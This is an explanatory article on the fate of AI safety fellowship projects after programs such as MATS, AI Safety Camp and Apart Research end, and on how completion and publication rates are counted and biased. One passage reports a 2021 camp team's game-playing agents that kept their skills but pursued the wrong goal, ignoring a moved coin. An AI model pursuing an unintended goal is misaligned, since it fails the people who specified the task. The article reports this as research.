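# What happens to AI safety fellowship projects after the program ends

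## What a fellowship project is, and where it stands on the last day

An AI safety fellowship is a fixed-length program in which people new to the field do a research project under an experienced mentor. The field aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and projects range from experiments on language models to draft text for regulatory standards. Some organizers call their program a "camp" or a "lab", and a participant, or fellow, may be called a scholar, a mentee or a team member. The fellows in one run of a program form a cohort, and all of them go through the main phase, which usually lasts 10 to 13 weeks and ends with a presentation. Most projects are unfinished at that point. Some continue with funding, some become papers, some continue in fellows' spare time or as part of a new job, and some stop.

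The numbers are not small. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, offered more than 130 projects for spring 2026. MATS (2026), whose initials stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, closed its winter cohort that March with 87 fellows and 54 posters. (Many fellows share a project, so a count of fellows is not a count of projects.)

### How a fellowship works

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, admission resembles applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants first apply to a track, a broad area such as policy or systems security. Those who get through then apply to streams, each a research agenda under one or more mentors. The process may include interviews, coding tests or work samples. Mentors rank applicants, applicants rank streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to produce a single offer.

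SPAR applicants choose from a public list of projects proposed by mentors. AI Safety Camp, an online program run largely by volunteers, also chooses projects before team members. For the 2026 camp, it took proposals from prospective project leads in September, helped refine them in October, and let each lead pick a team by late December. LASR Labs, in London, admits fellows first. They spend a "week 0" criticizing a handful of candidate projects, and staff then sort the fellows into teams of three or four by preference.

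This order affects how much research fits into the program. A camp team or a SPAR mentee has a question on the first day. Most MATS fellows work theirs out with their mentor in the early weeks, as MATS (2026) told applicants for its summer cohort. In either case, nobody yet knows whether the question is good. Garg calls such projects "more like a bet than a menu" in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a December 2026 survey of four programs' project lists.

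During the main phase, MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning, deadlines and stalled work but does not direct the science. Fellows hand in a research plan halfway through and present a poster at a symposium at the end. SPAR closes with an online Demo Day, where the best presentations win cash prizes. The 2025 rules in SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* also required midterm and final reports. Camp teams give ten-minute talks.

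Apart Research, a remote organization, starts much smaller, with a 48-hour hackathon. Teams with promising entries can develop them into research proposals in a stage called the Studio, and the teams with the best proposals enter a fellowship of several months.

| Program | Length | Hours | Pay | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | 40 a week | $1,600 a week in winter 2027, plus housing | Research plan, then a poster |
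| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Full-time, in person | £15,000, plus food and flights | One submitted paper per team |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 to 4 months | 10 or more a week for leads, 5 or more for members (2024 figure) | No funds for stipends when 2026 applications opened | A final talk; the rest varies by project |
| SPAR | 3 months | 5 to 20 a week | None as of 2025 | Demo Day presentation; reports in 2025 |
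| Apart Research | 48 hours, then 4 to 6 weeks, then 4 to 6 months | One weekend to begin with | Prizes and free computing at the hackathon | Short report, then a proposal, then a paper |

"Three months" can therefore mean very different amounts of work. A MATS fellow works 480 hours in a 12-week program, while a SPAR mentee works between 65 and 260. AI Safety Camp's minimum in 2024 was five hours a week for 15 weeks. That is 75 hours per person, or less than two full-time weeks, though a camp team pools the hours of several people. A LASR team of four has close to 2,000 hours for a single paper.

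The required outputs differ just as much, so no single test of "finished" could apply to every project. AI Safety Camp's list of projects for its 2026 camp included plans for a YouTube channel, a simulation of a market in computing permits, a forum post on the assumptions behind AI doom, and a library of circuits found in language models.

### Why the work is usually unfinished

Fellows don't spend all their time on research. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had fellows write a research plan, get to know the Bay Area's AI safety community, find collaborators and prepare a presentation, all while working on their projects. A fellow who spends three of ten weeks finding a workable question has seven left to answer it.

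The best evidence of what fellows leave unfinished comes from the extension phase that followed that cohort. Thirty-six fellows continued their research with support from April to July 2024, and MATS surveyed and interviewed some of them for a retrospective. Almost all had stayed because they were excited to continue their research. They generally felt that they had only started to build momentum in the ten-week main phase and were far from publishable results. Fellows often described the main phase as a "melting pot of ideas", a time to learn how the field talks and get a project going. They finished the experiments and wrote the papers during the extension.

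The respondents had all asked for more time and got it, so they did not include fellows who had finished in ten weeks or lost interest. Only 16 fellows answered at the end of the extension, and 18 about five months later. Still, MATS's own figures support the same conclusion, since they put the extension at roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the program.

Conference deadlines can also fall after a program's main phase ends. In 2024, the deadline for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, was May 22, seven weeks into the extension. Fellows who left at the end of the main phase had to meet it without the program's support.

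LASR Labs designed its program around finishing a paper. Choosing a project takes one week, and a team of three or four then works on it full-time and submits a paper within the remaining twelve weeks. But LASR accepts a preprint, which is posted publicly without waiting for peer review, as well as a submission to a conference or one of its smaller workshops. A team that submits for review in the last week gets the reviewers' decision, and has to make any revisions, after its members have dispersed.

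### The last day

AI Safety Camp has twice published its teams' own summaries of where they stood at the end of a camp. These are more useful than a list of highlights because they cover nearly every team, including some with little to show.

AI Safety Camp had six teams in 2021. One had trained game-playing agents that kept their skills in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. When the team moved the coin from its usual place at the end of the level, the agents ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The team had released a paper by the time the summaries appeared, and a workshop at ICML, another large machine learning conference, had accepted it. The other teams were further from finishing. A team studying whether neural networks divide into interpretable modules "ran out of time before fitting all the pieces together" and planned to continue over the summer. A third team had a cautious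 learning agent that avoided disasters in a small grid world, and some team members wanted to try harder environments. A fourth could generate simulated episodes that strongly activated chosen neurons in an agent, but the picture quality needed improvement.

Fourteen teams formed at the 2023 camp, and the twelve with published summaries were at a similar range of stages. A team reviewing the neuroscience of human values still had literature to read and expected to finish its report within a few months. Another, which tested whether language models' explanations match their answers, had findings and slides but no formal write-up yet. Koen Holtman's team had drafted text for the European Union's AI safety standards and planned a "Phase 2" until the end of the year. A group writing scenarios of uncontrollable AI was further along and had already published a map of failure paths, two stories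 and a video.

AI Safety Camp wrote of its 2023 teams that "most are continuing work". It had used the same words in 2021, so the statement is better read as an expectation than as a count. Teams also write such summaries just after presenting to an audience, when enthusiasm is high, and they can say they intend to work over the summer without committing to it.

These projects were part-time, and full-time fellows work far more hours before their final poster, but the MATS retrospective describes projects ending in much the same state. On its last day, a typical project has a poster or a short talk, some experiments that work in the simplest setting, others that are half run, and perhaps part of a draft. The participants know what they would do next.

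Fellows are also about to see less of their mentors. Former extension fellows told MATS that future extension fellows should plan for mentor absences and expect much less frequent contact than in the main phase. The first autumn cohort at MATS, part of a move to three cohorts a year, ended on December 4, 2026, and the next one starts on January 19, so a mentor who takes both has less than seven weeks between them. Organizers also turn quickly to the next cohort. Two staff ran AI Safety Camp's ninth camp for 159 participants, and the announcement that it had ended was mostly about the tenth.

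### What can happen next

A project can meet six fates after the main phase:

- Extension: the program or an outside funder supports further work on it. At MATS this lasts 6 or 12 months, and most of those who apply get in.
- Publication, as a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper. Workshop papers are shorter and get lighter review; a conference paper has passed the main review of a venue such as NeurIPS.
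- Unpaid continuation, in evenings and weekends or between jobs. SPAR describes it as common for teams to keep working together after the three months.
- Absorption into a job, a doctorate or a new organization, which takes over the question, the code or the wider agenda. The original project may lose its name on the way.
- A stop with a write-up. Nobody works on it any more, but there is a public account such as a forum post, a report or a documented code repository.
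- A stop without a write-up, where at most a poster or a set of slides remains.

The categories overlap because publication depends on what outsiders can read, while the others depend on whether anyone is still working on the project and who pays for their time. Within one project, a fellow can take an extension, post a preprint from it and then pursue the next question in a doctorate. The 2023 standards team is probably a similar case. Ariel Gil, a member of the team, wrote in January 2025 in support of an AI Safety Camp fundraiser that Gil's current work, the AI Standards Lab, was originally a camp project. Gil did not name the project, but the people and the subject match. If it was the standards team's project, the work went from volunteer drafting to an organization in under two years.

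A project's fate can also change. Teams often decide afresh whether to continue, because AI Safety Camp advises new teams not to commit to anything beyond the official end and to keep going only if they find that they work well together. A team that is continuing in April may have stopped by September without anyone announcing it. Some projects end before the last day. Before its 2024 final presentations, AI Safety Camp noted that a few had been dropped along the way. A follow-up that starts from the closing talks will miss these projects.

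Stopping is not always a failure, either. Apart Research designed its program as a funnel, and it regards letting a project go after the hackathon or the Studio as "a feature". By November 2025, hackathon teams had submitted 485 reports, while the Studio had supported 45 people in its first year. Nearly all of those weekend projects went no further in the program than the report.

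## How completion and later use are counted

A completion rate is the number of projects finished divided by the number started. Calculating one requires deciding whether to count projects or people, which of them to include in the denominator, what qualifies as finished, and how long to wait before checking. Programs make these decisions differently, often without stating them, and any of these decisions can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

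### People or projects

The published figures mostly count people rather than projects, since a program can email its alumni a survey. The rates for people and projects can differ most when teams are large. One edition of AI Safety Camp had 130 participants on 26 projects, or five per project. If ten of those projects led to a paper, the project rate would be 38%. If all five members of each successful team were authors, 50 of the 130 participants would have published, also 38%. If only two members of each of those teams stayed to finish the paper, the rate for people would drop to 20 of 130, or 15%. If all five were authors and one person from each of the other 16 teams published something unrelated, it would rise to 66 of 130, or 51%.

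Counts of people also overlap between programs. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* draws on 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, found through people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. Of these alumni, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and nine had moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp. When one of those nine publishes a paper, both programs can report a published alumnus, whichever program the work came from, so adding the programs' figures would count that person twice.

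### The MATS survey of 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 68% had published alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) during or since the program. The most common type of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers share their work.

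Of the 72 MATS alumni who answered the survey, 68%, or 49 people, had published. More than half of the alumni did not answer, so the survey can only put limits on the rate for all alumni. If 72 people are 46% of the total, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 of them did not answer. If none of those 85 had published, the rate for all alumni was 49 of 157, or 31%. If all of them had, it was 134 of 157, or 85%.

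The same calculation works for any survey. If a share *r* of alumni answers, and a share *p* of those has published, the true publication rate lies between *r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). These limits are 1 − *r* apart, which is the share who didn't answer. Here that is 54 percentage points, regardless of how many of the 72 had published.

Neither extreme is likely. Alumni who published probably have more reason to fill in the survey, so the true rate is more likely below 68% than above it. If the alumni who didn't respond published at half the rate of those who did, the total would be about 78 of 157, or 50%. That half rate is only a guess, which the survey can't confirm.

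MATS published its response rate. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), however, audited 17 programs, including courses as well as fellowships, and found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims. For the others that rely on a survey, readers can't work out how much the missing responses could change the results.

A survey's denominator depends on who replies and which replies are counted. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities, that is, trying to make AI systems more powerful. It then removed two people who had not completed any of the four programs. It also left out two others who did not answer until September 2024, too late for the statistics, which brought the figure down to 1.4%, or one person in 72. With those two included, it would have been 3 of 74, or 4.1%. These numbers are small and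 concern careers, but a completion rate can change in the same way. For example, if six of the twelve 2023 AI Safety Camp teams with published summaries had gone on to finish, the completion rate would be 50% among those twelve but 43% among the fourteen teams that formed.

For tracking fellowship projects, the wording of the question is a bigger problem than the response rate. MATS asked about any alignment research published since the start of the program. That includes a forum post from the third week, even if its author dropped the project when the program ended, and a paper on a different subject from a later job.

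The limits of 31% and 85% apply to alumni who have published something on alignment, whether or not it came from their fellowship project. MATS quotes one alum who had returned to a PhD at Imperial College and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a doctoral project. That person was continuing the fellowship work but may have had nothing to publish yet. Another alum it quotes was working on an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp, and could publish without ever returning to the MATS project. Some of the 49 known publishers may also have written about other things, so the share who published their fellowship project could be below 31%.

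### What counts as output

The 68% also counts forum posts as publications. If the 45% who had published LessWrong posts is a share of all respondents, leaving those posts out would give a figure between 23% and 68%, depending on how many of those people had also published something else.

In its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that 75% of fellows had published results "in some form", which could be a paper, a forum post or a codebase. Readers who see only that figure may assume it counts only papers. Of the fellows who had published, 57% had work accepted at a conference, which is 43% of all fellows.

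MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 responses and analysed 106 of them, from its fourth to eighth cohorts. Based on MATS's table of results by cohort, about 68 of the 106 (64%) reported a publication of some kind, and about 35 (33%) reported a paper at a top-tier conference. The stricter definition gives about half the rate for the same respondents.

This newer survey is a weaker source than the 2024 one. MATS gives no response rate for it, so upper and lower limits for all alumni can't be calculated, and blank answers are counted as "no". The written takeaways also don't match the results in places. They rank connections and credentials above direct skill development among the ways MATS helped, but research and technical skill is first in the table, with 32 mentions.

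MATS (2026) advises using the alumni survey only as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to respond. That is a reasonable concern, but the publication rate isn't strictly an upper bound, because counting blanks as "no" and including fellows who had only just finished both lower it.

Counting only papers would also classify a project that drafts text for a technical standard as unfinished, even if a standards body adopted all of the text.

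### Whether the work would have appeared anyway

A publication rate does not show how much the program contributed. MATS asked alumni about this in the 2024 survey and reports that for 78% of respondents, their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Ten percent said that MATS had sped it up by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Eight percent thought that the program had made the publication "much higher" in quality. The 78% presumably refers to respondents who had published, since only 68% of the whole group had, which would make it about 38 people.

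Alumni can report what they were planning before they joined more reliably than what they would have done if MATS had rejected them, and gratitude may affect their answers. Thomas-Walters also objects to pooling "possibly" with "probably". Someone who picks "possibly" has only declined to rule out that the program had an effect, while someone who picks "probably" is claiming that it likely did.

Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of alumni in the same survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered alignment research without MATS, so a high publication rate may partly reflect whom MATS admits. None of the 17 programs in the audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group.

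Ryan Kidd, who managed the 2024 survey for MATS, replied that the program is mainly meant to speed people up, and that not every outcome has to be one that would never have happened without it. On that view, the 10% and 14% are as relevant as the 78%. Kidd added that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just made the cut with those who just missed it, a method called regression discontinuity. Programs score applications, and differences of a few points near the threshold are close to chance, so the two groups should be similar in everything except admission. Their later publications are mostly public, so nobody would need to fill in a survey. Most programs would have to pool their data to get a usable result, because cohorts are small (LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time). The method also measures the effect only on applicants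 near the threshold. A commenter from ML4Good, a training program, objected that a cohort's three best participants often have more impact than all the others combined and are rarely near the threshold.

Such a study would be useful for judging a program, but it could not give a completion rate for projects, because rejected applicants have no fellowship project to follow. It could show that admission makes people more likely to publish without showing whether they published the work they began as fellows.

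### Looking people up instead of asking them

Evaluators can survey participants, or take a list of participants and search for what they have published. Arb Research, a consultancy, did both in its 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp.

The survey went to participants from all camps, and 24 people answered, about a tenth of all participants. Four of the 24 (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. To be cautious, Arb then assumed the camp had not been pivotal for anyone who didn't answer, which lowered the result to 4 of 249, or 1.6%. The opposite assumption gives 229 of 249, or 92%, so the survey barely narrows the range of possible answers.

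For the tracking, Arb Research examined 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It chose those camps because they were old enough for later work to have appeared, and because all three were online. Nobody in this group could drop out of the count by ignoring an email. But what Arb found still depended on what it looked for:

| What counts | People, of 101 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any written work on AI or AI safety, including forum posts | 67 | 66% |
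| A publication on AI or AI safety | 48 | 48% |
| A publication after the camp and none before, leaving out the camp project and work that followed from it | 21 | 21% |
| The same, but only people without earlier research experience who plausibly changed career because of the camp | 8 | 8% |

Arb's main results, the 21 and the 8, measure how many new researchers the camp produces. Arb left the camp project out of these counts on purpose. A participant who spends a year after the camp finishing the team's paper and then goes back to software engineering adds to neither number. Someone who abandons the project in its second week and later publishes on another topic can count in both. By this rule, the 2021 team's paper on game-playing agents that ignored the coin would not count either.

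The choice made sense for Arb's purpose, since Arb regarded new researchers as the camp's largest contribution. But it means that neither the 21% nor the 8% is a rate of follow-through. The 67 and the 48 don't measure follow-through either, because they cover written work of any origin.

Arb Research came closest to measuring the later use of projects when it asked participants whether they had mentioned their camp work in job applications. Fourteen of 20 had, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting grants or safety-related jobs. Mentioning a project in an application is a real use of it, but participants can do so without continuing the research.

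Arb had ties to the camp it assessed. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors are camp alumni. Sam Holton, who led the work, investigated independently, but the directors and organizers could comment before publication. Even so, Arb published the 1.6% alongside the more flattering numbers, and Thomas-Walters found no other program among the 17 that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

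Tracking also has errors, mostly undercounts. A search misses work that is not public or that appeared under a title nobody connects with the project. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one former participant recalled that a grant for follow-up work was missing from the camp's spreadsheets until the participant wrote to an organizer. Surveys tend to miss people with nothing to report, so using a survey and a search together helps correct for the errors of each, provided that they cover the same people and projects.

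### How long to wait

Any count also has a cutoff date, when some projects are still on their way to publication, a problem statisticians call censoring. Recording these projects as unpublished makes the publication rate too low.

In a hypothetical program, 20% of each cohort's projects appear as papers within six months of the program's end, 40% within a year and 60% within two years. A cohort of 50 projects that ended two years ago has 30 papers, and a cohort of 50 that ended six months ago has 10. The newer projects are doing as well as the older ones did at six months, but the publication rate seems to have fallen from 60% to 20%. Pooling the two cohorts gives 40 papers from 100 projects, which is not the rate for either cohort.

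Growth makes this worse. If the older cohort had 20 projects and the newer one 80, the pooled count would be 12 from the older cohort plus 16 from the newer, or 28 of 100. An expanding program can therefore report a falling publication rate even if its projects do as well as before. Such growth is realistic. According to Arb Research, AI Safety Camp grew from 32 participants at its fourth camp to 130 at its ninth, excluding project leads.

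The remedy is to compare cohorts at the same length of time after their programs ended. In the invented example, the older cohort had 10 papers six months after its last day, the same number as the newer cohort. This comparison requires a date for every publication, so survey data on whether people have published since the program isn't enough.

The 2025 MATS survey shows this effect. About 56 of 73 respondents from the fourth to seventh cohorts (77%) reported a publication, compared with about 12 of 33 from the eighth (36%). The eighth program ran in summer 2025 and MATS ran the survey in the third quarter of that year, so those fellows had barely finished or may still have been in the program. By May 2026, the publication tracker behind MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* listed at least one publication for 57 of 96 fellows from the eighth cohort (59%). The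 survey and the tracker did not cover exactly the same fellows, and their results can differ for other reasons, but the difference is in the direction that censoring would produce.

Citations, a common measure of later use, take even longer to appear because other researchers have to read a paper and then finish one of their own. A difference in citations between a new cohort and an old one therefore mostly reflects how long ago each cohort finished.

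No single waiting time suits every kind of result. Kidd wrote that MATS's most impactful outputs, such as new research organizations and field-defining research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. A count at three months would include forum posts and some preprints but miss most of the outputs Kidd describes.

Medical researchers have a more developed method, which counts individual projects. They start with the abstracts presented at a conference, which, like fellows' final posters, are dated records of pieces of work. Then they look for the full publication that came out of each one. *Non-dissemination in qualitative health research* followed 1,123 abstracts for six to eight years and found a publication for 867, or 77%. Half of those publications had appeared within 11 months, so a search that stopped then would have found publications for about 39% of the abstracts.

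They also wrote to the abstracts' authors, and found 113 of the 867 publications that way. Without those answers, the rate would have been 67%. But authors' answers need checking. *Publication bias in animal research* found publications for 62% of the abstracts from a 2008 critical care conference, with a median delay of 19 months. The researchers emailed authors about 39 abstracts for which they had at first found no publication. Thirteen replied, and four said the work had been published. None of the four papers matched its abstract, and two had come out years before the conference.

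A fellowship could use this method with little effort. MATS's winter 2026 cohort produced 54 posters, which would serve as the list of projects. Somebody would search for each project after six months, a year and two years, checking forums and code repositories as well as conference proceedings, and then ask the fellows about whatever was missing. They would also have to check that each result came from the project on the poster.

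## Funded extensions and staged programs

Organizers who expect most projects to be unfinished on the last day can plan for it in different ways. MATS pays most of its fellows to continue for another six months or a year. Apart Research gives every team one weekend, then offers more time and help to the most promising teams and expects the rest to stop.

### Getting into the MATS extension

Of its extensions, MATS has described the spring 2024 one in the most detail. Staff called it "5.1" because it followed the fifth cohort, whose main phase ran from January to mid-March. MATS chose fellows based on their mentor's endorsement, the grade on their research plan, and whether they already had funding from elsewhere.

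In the research plan, fellows name a way advanced AI could cause serious harm, explain how their research would make that less likely, and set out a project with specific goals. Ten MATS alumni graded that cohort's plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Since the plans were due in about the fifth week of ten, the graders were mostly judging proposals. A project whose main experiment failed in week eight could still have an excellent grade, so mentors were largely responsible for taking late results into account. Mentors tended to be generous, giving an average answer of 8.1 out of 10 when MATS asked how strongly they believed each fellow should get support to continue.

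The outside money usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants for early and speculative work, or from Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker. MATS valued these grants partly as an outside judgment of the research. Many fellows reused parts of their research plan in their LTFF applications, so alumni and grantmakers read much the same text, which made the grantmakers' judgment less independent. Thomas Larsen, an LTFF grantmaker, also ran a workshop for the fellows on how the fund made decisions.

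Of the 63 fellows in the cohort, 50 applied for the extension and MATS accepted 36, which is 72% of applicants and 57% of the cohort. The later retrospective on the extension does not cover the projects of the other 27 fellows, who either didn't apply or weren't accepted.

### Four months with less supervision

The extension ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, although fellows could start later. It had little formal structure. Fellows mostly planned around conference deadlines, such as the NeurIPS deadline in May and the deadline a week later for an interpretability workshop at ICML.

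The usual base was the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in London. MATS reported in its retrospective that 45% of the fellows worked from there and 11% from FAR Labs, a shared office in Berkeley. The rest worked remotely, mainly for personal reasons or because of visas. Visas were also one reason for choosing London, since a foreign researcher could do independent work there for up to six months, but usually for only three months at a time in the United States. Of those who signed up for the London office, 58% came regularly and 17% came rarely or never.

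Mentors had less time for fellows than in the main phase, and research managers partly made up for this. MATS had first tried research management in the previous extension, in autumn 2023. Until then, staff had offered optional coaching on planning, productivity and careers. In the trial, a staff member held a compulsory weekly meeting with each fellow working under the mentor Ethan Perez. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute it needed, and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez, who then got a written report. Perez told MATS that the notes were adding "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins".

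By spring 2024 MATS had two research managers in London and offered their help to every extension fellow by default. They met fellows weekly, helped them set priorities and write conference submissions, and advised them on working with their mentors. Fellows found this help more useful than they had in the main phase, largely, MATS thought, because mentors were less involved during the extension. Some fellows, especially junior ones who had rarely worked with a manager, weren't sure what to ask for. MATS also concluded that its research managers could give more guidance on project planning, because fellows tend to focus on hands-on tasks.

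MATS's published estimates of how much research managers add cover only the main phase. The median fellow in that winter's cohort said research management had increased what they accomplished by 10% and gained them 10 productive hours. Ten hours is only 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks, so either the advice also made the other 390 hours more productive, or fellows can't estimate this very well.

All 36 extension fellows worked full-time and none left early. This finding is more reliable than most of the others because staff would have known it without a survey. The 16 or 18 fellows who compared their output with their initial goals divided equally between falling short, meeting the goals and exceeding them, so each group had only five or six people. Some fellows had trouble with motivation, some felt isolated without the daily contact of the main phase, and others liked the freedom. Sara Price,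 one of the fellows, thought the extension was "the most valuable part of MATS" because it left more time to explore independently and to collaborate with people in other streams.

### What the fellows had published

MATS reports the main result of the extension inconsistently. According to the summary of its retrospective, 75% of fellows had published in some form and 57% of those had work accepted at a conference, which is 43% of all fellows. Further down, MATS wrote that around 57% of "the total cohort" had published a peer-reviewed paper. With 36 fellows, 43% is about 15 people and 57% is about 21.

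Eighteen fellows took part in the follow-up about five months after the extension, and the career figures in the retrospective all match whole numbers of people out of 18 (the 61% working full-time on AI safety would be 11 people). The publication figures don't match as neatly. The best fit is that 14 of the 18 (78%) had published something and 8 of those 14 (57%) had work accepted at a conference. If so, the summary is right, and the share of all fellows with work accepted at a conference is 8 of 18, or 44%. On the other reading, 57% of all 18 would be slightly more than ten people. This is only a reconstruction from rounded figures, and MATS may have counted publications in some other way.

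Whichever wording is right, only 18 of the 36 fellows answered the follow-up survey. If the percentages describe those 18, between 38% and 88% of all the fellows had published in some form. The range for peer-reviewed work, allowing for both wordings, is 21% to 79%. The earlier survey, at the end of the extension, had 16 responses, mainly from fellows based at LISA, so it is weak evidence about those who worked remotely.

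Even the low ends of these ranges show that the extension period produced finished work. By December 2024, at least eight or so fellows had something accepted at a conference, though most of them had ended the main phase far from publishable results. But the ranges count fellows, so a paper shared by two fellows counts twice. "Accepted to a conference" may also include its workshops, which several fellows were aiming for. The counts also leave out later acceptances, and some papers were probably still under review when MATS stopped collecting data.

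The figures can't show how much of this was due to the extension. Mentors had endorsed these fellows, alumni had graded their plans, and most had persuaded a funder to pay for the work. Many would probably have published something anyway, even if it took longer. Comparing them with the fellows who left in March would have the same problem, because MATS had picked the 36 for their promise.

### Longer extensions, paid for by MATS

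For the cohort that started in January 2025, MATS still offered a four-month extension, and admission depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and outside funding. For the next cohort, *Apply to MATS 8.0!* (Kidd, 2025) described an extension of 6 to 12 months and no longer mentioned outside funding as a condition. Admission would depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan, in which fellows and reviewers don't know each other's identities.

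MATS described the extension as fully funded in its call for the summer 2026 cohort. In August 2026 it announced an extension stipend of $7,680 a month, plus computing, for the winter 2027 cohort. The stipend is 20% higher than in the main phase and comes to about $46,000 over six months. Fellows no longer have to write a grant application in the last weeks of the main phase, when they are also trying to finish experiments. But MATS has given up the outside judgment it used to value, and now chooses the fellows, pays them and reports on how they did.

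For fellows who continue, the extension has also become the longer part of the program. A fellow who does 12 weeks and then a six-month extension spends about two-thirds of the time in the extension, and one who extends for a full year spends about four-fifths.

After the summer 2025 MATS program, 75 of 98 fellows (77%) went on to a six-month extension, according to MATS. MATS accepts roughly 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension. If that rate held for summer 2025, about 94 of the 98 fellows must have applied. Only 57% of the spring 2024 cohort continued, because a smaller share of fellows applied and MATS accepted a smaller share of those who did.

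The share of fellows who receive an extension and the share of applicants who do are now so close that they are easy to confuse, and MATS itself has not kept them distinct. In its call for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS wrote that over 80% of "fellows" receive an extension. Three months later, for winter 2027, it wrote that more than 80% of candidates who apply secure one, which fits the other figures better. Both shares count people rather than projects. A fellow can use an extension to start a new question, and MATS doesn't publish how many of the original projects continue.

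Pivotal Research, another London program, has a similar arrangement. Its notice for the early 2026 cohort, *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*, reported that 70% of the fellows in its most recent cohort who applied for an extension received funding, for up to six months. This figure should be compared with MATS's 80%, since both are shares of applicants. Calculating what share of the whole Pivotal cohort continued would require knowing how many fellows applied.

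Recent extension cohorts have had 70 to 80 fellows, about twice as many as in spring 2024, according to MATS's job notice *Extension Program Manager* (2026). MATS also wrote in the notice that fellows "typically have at least one publication at a major ML conference" by the end, but it gave no figure, and the notice is meant to attract applicants. The claim looks optimistic given the earlier results, which on the more likely reading show that fewer than half of the spring 2024 respondents had a conference acceptance of any kind. However, those fellows had four months and current fellows have at least six, so the claim could be true by now. MATS could settle the question by publishing a count for one complete extension cohort.

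### Fellows who still need outside money

The LTFF, which was part of EA Funds at the Centre for Effective Altruism, closed in August 2026. One of its managers explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they wanted to work on other things. The manager also found that many of the most exciting grants, including some to individuals, took disproportionate time because they were legally complicated.

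Two years earlier, this would have removed one of the two usual ways to pay for a MATS extension. Now it mainly affects fellows MATS turns down for extensions and people leaving programs that can't pay for further work. The LTFF had suited them unusually well. From 2017 onwards it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000, which is close to what MATS now pays a fellow for six months.

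Applicants who were already waiting should still get an answer. The LTFF's managers set aside $2.8 million, about three-quarters of the remaining balance, for existing applications and other projects within the fund's scope. Much of that will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors fund projects together with advice from evaluators. The managers passed applications on to the platform if the applicants had agreed to share them, so those people don't have to apply again.

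New applicants can also turn to Lightcone Commons, which can make grants to individuals. It expects to give out $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with further rounds about every three months. Even $15 million is more than two-fifths of what the LTFF granted in nine years. The total money available for small projects therefore doesn't seem to be shrinking, although unfinished fellowship projects have to compete with everything else on the platform.

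The other option is the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which started with the last quarter of the balance, a seed grant of about $1 million. Its grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, individuals can apply at any time, and it also supports training for researchers, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Six months' pay to finish a project appears to fit well within these terms. But the whole seed grant would cover only 21 people at MATS's stipend rate, so the number of projects the fund can support depends heavily on how much more it can raise.

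The new fund's priorities may be a bigger obstacle. EA Funds argued in its announcement that the field has plenty of ways to find and develop people, including fellowships, but too few ways to start organizations. It wants to back people who are starting something new. A fellow with a half-finished experiment can apply, but may do better by presenting the remaining work as a new project with its own aims. EA Funds also warned that replies would take longer in the first few months. MATS's autumn cohort finished on December 4, less than four months after the fund opened, so fellows leaving without an extension may face a gap in income while they wait.

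### Apart Research's stages

MATS puts applicants through a demanding selection process before they do any research in the program, and most of those admitted can stay for nine months or more. Apart Research instead opens its hackathons to almost anyone, then chooses projects for its Studio (4 to 6 weeks) and Fellowship (4 to 6 months) based on what the teams have produced.

Apart Research wants most projects to stop early because the later stages cost much more per person. It told donors in November 2025 that a weekend hackathon for more than 300 people costs about $12,500, or roughly $40 per person. A place in the Studio costs about $1,000 and a place in the Fellowship about $5,000. These amounts are far below MATS's because they cover staff support for a remote, part-time program, while MATS also pays fellows' living costs. Partner companies supply Apart's computing for free.

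Short early trials help in a field where nobody knows which questions are good, because participants who stop after a weekend have lost little and have written a report. But two days suit some ideas better than others. A team testing a language model for a particular bad behavior can have a graph by Sunday evening, while a team working on a mathematical definition may have nothing to show. Staff who select by output will tend to keep the first kind of project. Apart hasn't published a follow-up of the projects it let go, so we can't tell how often it dropped a good one.

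Readers might expect Apart Research's totals to show how many projects pass each stage. The table compares the November 2025 figures with those in Apart's fundraising appeal earlier that year, before its funding was due to run out in June.

| | First half of 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 42 | 45 |
| Hackathon participants | More than 3,500 | More than 5,000 |
| Hackathon reports | Not given | 485 |
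| People supported in the Studio | 40 | 45 |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 22 | 22 |

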